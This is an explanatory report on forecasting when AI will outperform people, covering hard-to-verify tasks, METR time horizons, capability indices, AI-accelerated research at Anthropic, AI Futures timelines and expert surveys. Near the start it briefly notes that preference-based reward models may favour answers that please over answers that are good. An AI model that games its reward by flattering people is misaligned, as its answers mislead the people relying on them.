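There is no reliable way to check the answer to a question such as whether to enter the Brazilian market. The result might take three years to appear, and by then exchange rates and competitors will have affected it too. The company can also try only one answer, so it never finds out how the others would have done. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of the same difficulty.

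In fields that have no checker for answers, developers use substitutes. The oldest is a second model that learns from people's preferences and scores answers as people might. It can score almost anything, but it may reward answers that are pleasing rather than good. A newer substitute is a checklist. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model judges each requirement separately and gives partial credit, so the model being trained can still learn from an answer that meets seven requirements out of ten. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on medical and scientific questions, checklists gave consistently better results than a single overall verdict.

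These methods are already part of ordinary training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly available model whose developers used fixed rules to check code and logic. For tasks without a clear answer, they had another model compare each response with a reference response.

A missing checker therefore slows AI's progress but does not stop it. However, a checklist includes only what its writer thought of, and a reference response is limited by its author's ability, so it is less clear that these methods can take AI past the best people, as checkers have done in mathematics.

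### What else affects the order

Recorded examples help because a model can learn a good deal from them before it attempts anything itself. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, including corrections, but companies keep merger talks secret, so a model has few records of them to learn from. A simulator can make up for some missing examples by letting a model practise cheaply, provided it resembles the real thing. Simulators for robots often don't, which is why robots do much better in simulated kitchens than in real ones.

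Longer tasks give an AI more chances to make mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Length matters less when the AI can check its progress and correct itself. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. They did much worse on work that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

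Some knowledge never gets written down. An experienced payroll clerk knows which manager sends in timesheets late and which odd-looking bonus is genuine. A company can give an AI its files and messages, which may tell it much of what the clerk knows, but not what people know only from having been there.

Practising physical work is slow and expensive. A model can write a thousand programs in the time a robot takes to load a dishwasher, and the robot can break dishes while it learns.

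How serious errors are in a field affects both how an AI can learn the work and how reliable it must be before people use it. An advertising team can try twenty AI-written headlines on real customers and drop the bad ones. A hospital can't let a model learn drug doses that way, and it would also demand far higher reliability before using one. An AI could be better than the average nurse at calculating doses and still not be good enough for the hospital to rely on it alone.

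People can keep a job that AI does better because a human signature is required, or because a counterparty may insist on dealing with somebody who can commit the company. These barriers have little to do with ability, and they can disappear quickly if a legislature or an insurer changes its rules.

### METR's tests of judgement

The test-design task comes from the update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment and colleagues, which added tasks that depend on judgement. METR's staff graded the designs. As the intended users, they were well placed to judge whether a design was useful, but their grades are still the opinion of a single organisation.

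The models are improving at this task. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This seems inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, but the bar is presumably lower than the standard for a test that METR would run.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test was probably the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), which METR (2026) had already used in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. There is no reference answer to whether people have free will, but it is easier to agree on whether a particular objection to a particular argument is good. Each item therefore pairs a position with a critique of it, and people rate the critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as strength, clarity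 and correctness (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*).

One argument is meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters rated the strength of this objection 0, 0 and 0.1, because the premise only reports what the aunt believes. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated it 0.9. The human raters preferred the critique that the second premise already makes a moral claim, because "all her beliefs" includes her moral ones.

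The test scores a model by how far its ratings differ from a person's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a version in which the overall rating makes up half of the score, so a model that gives 0.9 overall where the person gave 0 loses 0.45 points on that alone. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the dataset. She and the other raters discussed their large disagreements, which should have removed some obvious mistakes. But a model with better judgement than hers would still lose points wherever it disagreed with her, so the test is much better suited to showing that AI falls short of careful people than to showing that AI has surpassed them.

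In an earlier evaluation in June, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested (METR, 2026). However, it showed poor judgement on an open-ended research task, choosing bad measures of success and prioritising the wrong information, mistakes that could make a manager's report useless despite hard work.

The journalist Hamza Faisal notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that there are only a few of these judgement tasks. They are good evidence that AI is worse at judgement than at programming, but they provide little evidence of how fast its judgement is improving.

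### Does skill at checkable work carry over to judgement?

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and is improving quickly there too. He thinks that many people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. Models also apply some of what they learn from checkable tasks to others. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest, but he expects four more years of current trends to produce superhuman AI at many hard-to-check tasks. This could happen sooner if AI finds a more efficient way to learn, and he argues that the search for one is itself a checkable task.

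The case against this comes largely from data on everyday work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the longest task AI can complete with 80% reliability, one from benchmarks and one from the companies' own records. The benchmark estimate is 33 times the figure from OpenAI's records and 41 times the figure from Google's. Naam attributes the gap partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that are easy to grade.

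Todd and Naam could both be right about the present gap. METR's benchmark figures have been doubling about every four months, so Naam's factor of 33, or about five doublings, is a lag of about 20 months. That is roughly the "couple of years" that Todd describes. If Todd is right, everyday work will follow the benchmarks at a fairly constant distance, but Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. A few months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap will keep growing, especially as real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in other ways. For example, some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses.

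The experiments by Cooper and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether skill carries over from one field to another. More capable models were generally better at rating arguments, which suggests that it does. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, although this had greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. The models tested are now more than a year old.

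On balance, AI's judgement is improving, and an organisation shouldn't assume that work is safe from AI just because it is hard to check. Todd's estimate of four years is much less certain, because it depends on trends that nobody has measured well for this kind of work.

### Rating four corporate functions

The table rates four functions on the seven factors. A 2 means the factor favours AI, a 1 means its effect is mixed, and a 0 means it holds AI back. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

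| Factor | Software testing | Tax compliance | Negotiating a merger | Hospital nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, reliable check | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recorded examples or a simulator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Short tasks | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Little tacit or local knowledge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No physical action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheap errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No personal authority needed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
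| Total | 12 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

Software testing scores highest because developers can plant faults in a program and count how many the AI finds. It loses one point because a tester needs local knowledge of what the customer wanted, and another because a missed fault can be costly.

In tax compliance, software can check the sums and many of the rules, and it can learn from a company's years of old returns. But the company may find out only in an audit years later whether a doubtful deduction was acceptable, and somebody has to take responsibility for the return.

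A merger negotiation takes months, and nobody learns what a different offer would have achieved. The negotiator has to anticipate an opponent, which METR's June report found AI agents bad at, and the board has to approve the result. Nursing consists of shorter tasks, and a patient's temperature or blood pressure gives quick feedback on some of them. But nurses also lift, wash and inject patients, and notice when one looks worse than the day before.

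By total score, AI would surpass people first in software testing, then in tax compliance, nursing and finally merger negotiation. However, merger negotiation should probably come before nursing. Nurses can't do their job without touching patients, so the 0 for physical action outweighs nursing's advantage elsewhere. Negotiators work mainly with words and numbers, which suits AI better.

#### How such a rating can fail

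Adding up points assumes that strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, but nursing shows that sometimes it can't. The last two factors also have more effect on whether an organisation will use AI than on whether AI is better than people. For example, an AI might be better than people at negotiating mergers for years before any board let it do so alone.

A single score for a function also hides differences between its tasks. Writing up nursing notes is desk work, and AI could surpass people at it about as soon as in tax compliance. Even a narrower category, such as AI research, can be uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex programming tasks related to inference (running finished models), even though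 code is supposed to be easy for AI.

Some tasks don't fit the pattern. Reading a clock is a short task, mistakes do little harm, answers are easy to check, and a computer could draw millions of clocks for practice. It would rate near the top, yet the best models early in 2026 read only about half of the clocks correctly. Perhaps developers had made little effort to train models for it. The factors leave out how much money and effort developers put into a field, and a large market can attract enough of both to overcome a low score.

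The scores can also go out of date, for example if somebody builds a convincing simulator of merger talks. Even accurate scores give only the order in which fields will be overtaken, so tax compliance could follow software testing by six months or ten years.

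## Forecasting from measured trends

To estimate when AI will surpass people in a field, forecasters measure how fast it has improved and extend the trend. Some track the length of the tasks AI can complete, others combine many benchmarks into one score, and a few also model how AI speeds up its own development. Nearly all the data come from programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, so these forecasts are least reliable for work that depends on judgement.

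### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The idea comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

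1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI.
2. It averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate.
3. It runs the AI six times on each task, and a program scores every run.
4. It fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for each task length.
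5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the following form, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time people take:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a 50% chance and 1.39 at 80%. More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose α is 3, β is 0.6 and *t* is in minutes. At 50% success, the left side is 0, so log2(t) is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 and the time horizon is 32 minutes. At 80%, log2(t) is (3 − 1.39) ÷ 0.6 = 2.7 and the time horizon is about six and a half minutes. A model that completes half of all half-hour tasks may therefore reach 80% success only on tasks about a fifth as long.

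A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI can work alone, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. With a 50% horizon, the chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the AI again after a failure will not help with the tasks it always fails.

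The people whom METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

#### The November 2026 update

In 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information that Faisal relays. The shorter doubling time raises the horizon's yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to tenfold.

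#### Turning a doubling time into a date

If the doubling time D stays constant, the time until AI reaches a target length is

t = D × log2(target ÷ current)

In METR's May 2026 figures, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. For AI to complete 40-hour tasks with the same reliability, that horizon would have to grow 12.9-fold, or about 3.7 doublings. This would take 13 months at 3.6 months per doubling, until around June 2027, or 26 months at seven months per doubling, until July 2028.

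The forecast can also start from GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. Its time horizon of a working week first has to be converted to an 80% horizon, because METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as on the invented curve above, it is about eight hours, and the faster doubling time gives a date of May 2027, close to the earlier answer. If it is a tenth as long, the date is September 2027.

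Other starting values lead to very different dates. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons and got 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best model on 1 September 2026. He reports that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's records of its own work, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

| Starting value at 80% success | Doublings to 40 hours | Date if D is 3.6 months | Date if D is 7 months |
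|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 3.7 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 8 hours (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, rough conversion) | 2.3 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| 26.7 hours (Naam's conversion from ECI scores, September 2026) | 0.6 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's own work, autumn 2026) | 7.6 | Around the start of 2029 | Early 2031 |

The starting value matters at least as much here as the doubling time. The first three rows cover benchmark tasks and the last covers real work in a single company, so an organisation that wants to forecast when AI could do its own work needs to know what length of task AI can complete there now. Applying METR's latest figure to, say, preparing a budget would be a mistake.

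#### How wrong can the horizons be?

The error bars are wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Earlier intervals were narrower, at a factor of about two in each direction according to one METR researcher's notes on the method's limits (METR, 2026), but they widened as models began to solve nearly all the tasks in the collection.

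The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks in the original collection, of which 66 take people no more than 30 seconds and seven are AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but METR still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds longer tasks, but METR only estimated how long people would take on them, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive.

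Human times were already incomplete for the shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier collection had no valid measured time, so METR used an expert's figure. It also found that tasks mostly get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, but that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

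Even a technical setting can shift the results. METR fits its curves with a penalty that keeps them from following random noise too closely. In March it found that the penalty had made the curves too shallow. This had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened the 80% horizons of all models. METR (2026) describes the correction.

The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and they rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change how fast the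 horizons grow. The doubling time would be wrong if the errors grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data from METR.

The doubling time may also change. METR compared three growth curves for models released up to March 2025, and exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that steady exponential growth and growth with a shrinking doubling time fit equally well. Their forecasts diverge more the further ahead they go. For a task that would take a person 125 years, steady growth gives a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, and one of the accelerating curves gives July 2028 to March 2032. The same analysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by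 an order of magnitude, which would move the dates in the table by about a year at the faster doubling time.

The figures apply to software and similar work. METR's researcher reports that horizons in mathematics were about the same, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is five to seven doublings, or roughly 19 to 24 months at the recent pace. If horizons for computer operation are growing at a similar rate, a forecaster can estimate when they will reach a given length by adding this delay to the date for software. However, the gap was measured on older models and may have changed.

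### Capability indices

A time horizon requires somebody to time people on every task. The ECI, Epoch AI's single scale for many benchmarks, avoids this by using only the scores of AI models. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

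This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. Suppose also that *a* is 1 for both benchmarks. Model A's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty. The formula gives 10% when C is 2.2 below D, so the hard benchmark is 2.2 points more difficult than the easy one. Model B's capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, so model B is 2.2 points above model A and should score about 90% on the easy benchmark.

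The points have no meaning outside the scale. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 doesn't make it 2% better at anything than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lee puts at 162. More fundamentally, Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same amount of heat at any temperature. A straight line on one scale could be a curve on another, equally reasonable scale, so a claim such as "twice as fast" depends on the scale used. A forecast of when a model will reach a particular score is less affected.

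#### Why scores follow an S-curve

The ECI formula gives a curve shaped like a stretched S, on which scores rise slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of progress. A model that improves from 2% to 4% seems to have gained little, and one that improves from 10% to 20% seems to have gained five times as much. Log-odds give a different picture:

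- From 2% to 4%: ln(0.04 ÷ 0.96) − ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = 0.71
- From 10% to 20%: ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) − ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 0.81

If an AI system's score starts at 2% and improves by 0.8 in log-odds every quarter, its next eight quarterly scores will be about 4%, 9%, 18%, 33%, 53%, 71%, 85% and 92%. The score gains seven percentage points in the first half-year and 38 in the two quarters when it rises from 33% to 71%, although the improvement in log-odds is constant. A straight line through the first two scores, 2% and 4%, would predict 18% after two years instead of 92%.

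AI scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, a gain of 6.6 in log-odds, or 0.8 about every seven weeks. These figures are approximate because the benchmark changed slightly during that time. The rise still shows why an organisation shouldn't dismiss a test of its own work because AI scores only 5%. How long AI took to get from 2% to 5% matters more than the score itself.

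The method needs care near the lowest and highest possible scores. Random guessing on questions with four options scores about 25%, and faulty questions may limit the highest achievable score to, say, 90%. Log-odds calculated on a range of 0% to 100% are then misleading. The log-odds of a score of exactly 0% are undefined, so the curve can't predict when a model that has never succeeded will start to.

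#### Placing people on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added people to a scale of this kind by treating each group of people as if it were another AI model. It took human scores from published studies and used the same calculation to place them on the scale.

| Group | Capability | When frontier models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
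| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Nearly reached when the strongest model in the data was GPT-5 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

The group estimated the last date by drawing a straight line through the scores of the top three models at each point in time. The 95% interval, May 2027 to March 2028, covers uncertainty about the line but not the possibility that progress speeds up, slows down or bypasses some fields.

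Data on human performance are very sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. The scores for top performers come from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on a set of competition problems, and the best player on GeoBench, a geography benchmark. Even where there are more data, scores differ between studies. Experts with or working towards PhDs scored 81% on a set of science questions in one study, while PhD-level experts scored 70% on the same questions in another. That gap is 0.63 in log-odds, not much smaller than the gap between 2% and 4%.

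A single scale also can't fit both people and AI well, because AI's abilities are much more uneven than people's. The group therefore left out eight of its 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, average humans scored higher than domain experts, because studies had tested the average people mostly on common-sense questions and the experts mostly on difficult science.

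The group points out that its results cover only well-defined technical questions, not whole jobs. Even for such questions, the date when AI is projected to overtake "top performers" in general is a poor guide to when it will do so in a particular field. In mathematics, for example, AI already solves open problems that the world's mathematicians could not, more than a year before the projected date.

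A later version of this work, from the end of August 2026, replaces the single scale with four.

| Skill | AI's position in late August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Long tasks on a computer | About level with skilled generalists | Past a committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, below domain experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
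| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, since nobody has tested frontier models on them | None |

The four scales predict scores much better than the single scale, and they suit organisations better because a law firm and a laboratory need different skills. But the models' lead in science mostly reflects how much they remember. On one test, chemistry specialists scored only 43%, against 81% for the best model, because the questions cover the whole subject and no chemist works on all of it.

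The extra detail also leaves less data to support each estimate. Only 6% of the possible combinations of benchmark and test-taker have a score, so the calculation needs added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as an average person at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs produced a different result, in which AI would soon pass every human group at long computer tasks but was still below average humans at puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 games came within weeks of these projections, so the projected dates for puzzles may be too late.

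### When AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters usually extend trends in time horizons and capability indices at a constant rate. But AI now does part of the research that improves it. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, capabilities will arrive earlier than these forecasts predict.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, in which models work without tools, but with only about a year of earlier data it could easily have missed one. The results don't show whether AI's own contribution to research caused the speed-up, because companies also spent more on reinforcement learning in these same fields.

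#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

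METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

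When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The 1.4 figure may be more useful to an organisation that buys AI from several suppliers, because it describes the whole market.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and stressed that this was very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

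Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published data points are so few that they also fit another explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits quite well. Mythos belongs to a new and larger family of models, and a company can't repeat such a jump every few months. On this reading, some of the acceleration has already ended.

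Anthropic's own estimates were in the same range. In August, it stated in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

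#### Measuring the speed-up directly

An experiment can show more clearly than a trend how much AI helps a researcher. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making it 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task whose result a computer can measure. Because it compared two AI models with each other, the speed-up over working without AI could be larger.

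It is getting hard to measure how much AI speeds up work compared with not using it. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20% in early 2025. When it tried to repeat the study with newer tools, many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of the tasks without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably made the measured speed-up too low, since the people who benefited most stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time participants who ran several AI agents at once.

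Companies often ask their staff how much AI speeds them up instead of measuring it. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, staff reported an average fourfold speed-up in coding. Such answers are doubtful because people who believed that AI was speeding them up have turned out to be slower. Anthropic used an earlier survey in its February risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to that survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

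Thomas Kwa of METR instead uses the amount of code that Anthropic produces as evidence. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could finish at most twice as many projects, so they would need at most twice as much code. If code output rises by more than that, they must be using code in place of other work, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which to test. Another possibility is that the extra code might be worth little. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of his assumptions.

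#### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its model simulates many possible futures in which AI takes over a growing share of AI research. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said they preferred to use how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace them.

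They also published a simplified version that a reader can work through by hand. It forecasts an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's estimates were:

- Programmers currently work 2 times as fast with AI.
- The gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every 5 months.
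- An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times.

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. This date depends heavily on the starting gain of 1. The table starts from August 2026 and changes only that number.

| Current speed-up | Basis | Months needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of METR's flawed experiment | 44 | Spring 2030 |
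| 1.2 times | High end of the same experiment | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |

In August, after weighing the full model and other considerations, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. Lifland's range was especially wide, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

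In November the group revised its forecasts to earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this arriving before 2029 at 50%. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

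METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. From METR's doubled pace and the 80% share due to AI, the group calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, and their median date for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required the futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations from staff surveys or from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

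#### How far to trust the 2027 date

The AI Futures Project keeps only the simulated futures that match one measurement, so its forecast depends on that measurement being right. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one in 25 of the simulated futures matched. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, as METR thinks possible, the project has kept unusually fast futures and discarded more realistic ones. The project acknowledges that its analysis of why the old model went wrong is preliminary, and that it published quickly because it considered the matter urgent.

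Computing power could also limit the acceleration. Suppose that coding and analysis take up 60% of a research project and waiting for experiments on scarce chips takes up 40%. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) = about 2.2 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. More chips would raise this limit, and so would AI that chose better experiments or learned as much from smaller ones. The AI Futures Project therefore pays close attention to AI's "research taste", its skill at deciding what to try.

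The 1.7 figure is remarkable if correct, because in this example AI would have to make the coding and analysis more than three times as fast to make the whole project 1.7 times as fast.

The gap Naam found between benchmarks and companies' own records is also a problem for forecasts of this kind. The 80% horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both, and outsiders can't settle the question because of the company's redactions.

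A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, but the evidence is too weak for an organisation to treat it as the expected outcome. The other methods give similar dates, but this adds less support than it seems to, because the forecasts share evidence. METR's assessment relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI, most of the AI Futures revision relies on METR's assessment, and the benchmarks behind all of them favour tasks that a computer can check. If progress on those tasks stopped carrying over to other work, all the forecasts would be wrong in the same direction.

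## Forecasting by asking experts, and how past forecasts fared

Forecasters can extend a trend only where somebody has measured one, and nobody has measured a time horizon for surgery or shop work. Expert surveys can cover any field, but the dates they produce depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In the past two years, AI has mostly advanced faster than those dates implied.

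### How a survey produces a date

In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues worked with the research group AI Impacts to run the largest survey of AI researchers. They questioned 2,778 people, all of whom had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The respondents know the technology well but, as Grace and colleagues admit, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

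None of them simply named a year. The question about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, described on AI Impacts' wiki, went through these steps:

1. Half of the respondents said in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every year.
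3. They averaged all the curves.
4. They read off the year in which the average reached 50%, which was 2047.

The result can differ from the date a typical researcher expects. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2035 at 90%, 40% and 35%. The average is 55%, so the survey would report that the milestone will probably arrive by 2035, although two of the three think it probably won't. The median is 40%, which would give a later date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that switching from the mean to the median changes the results a lot, but expresses very little confidence that the median is better. Using a more flexible curve in the second step hardly changes the results. The paper most firmly recommends showing how widely the individual answers vary, because a single year like 2047 hides this.

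The two versions of the question in the first step also gave very different dates. The forecast reached a 50% chance in about 2040 (after 17 years) when people named years, and in about 2057 (after 34 years) when they gave probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between the 2022 survey and this one.

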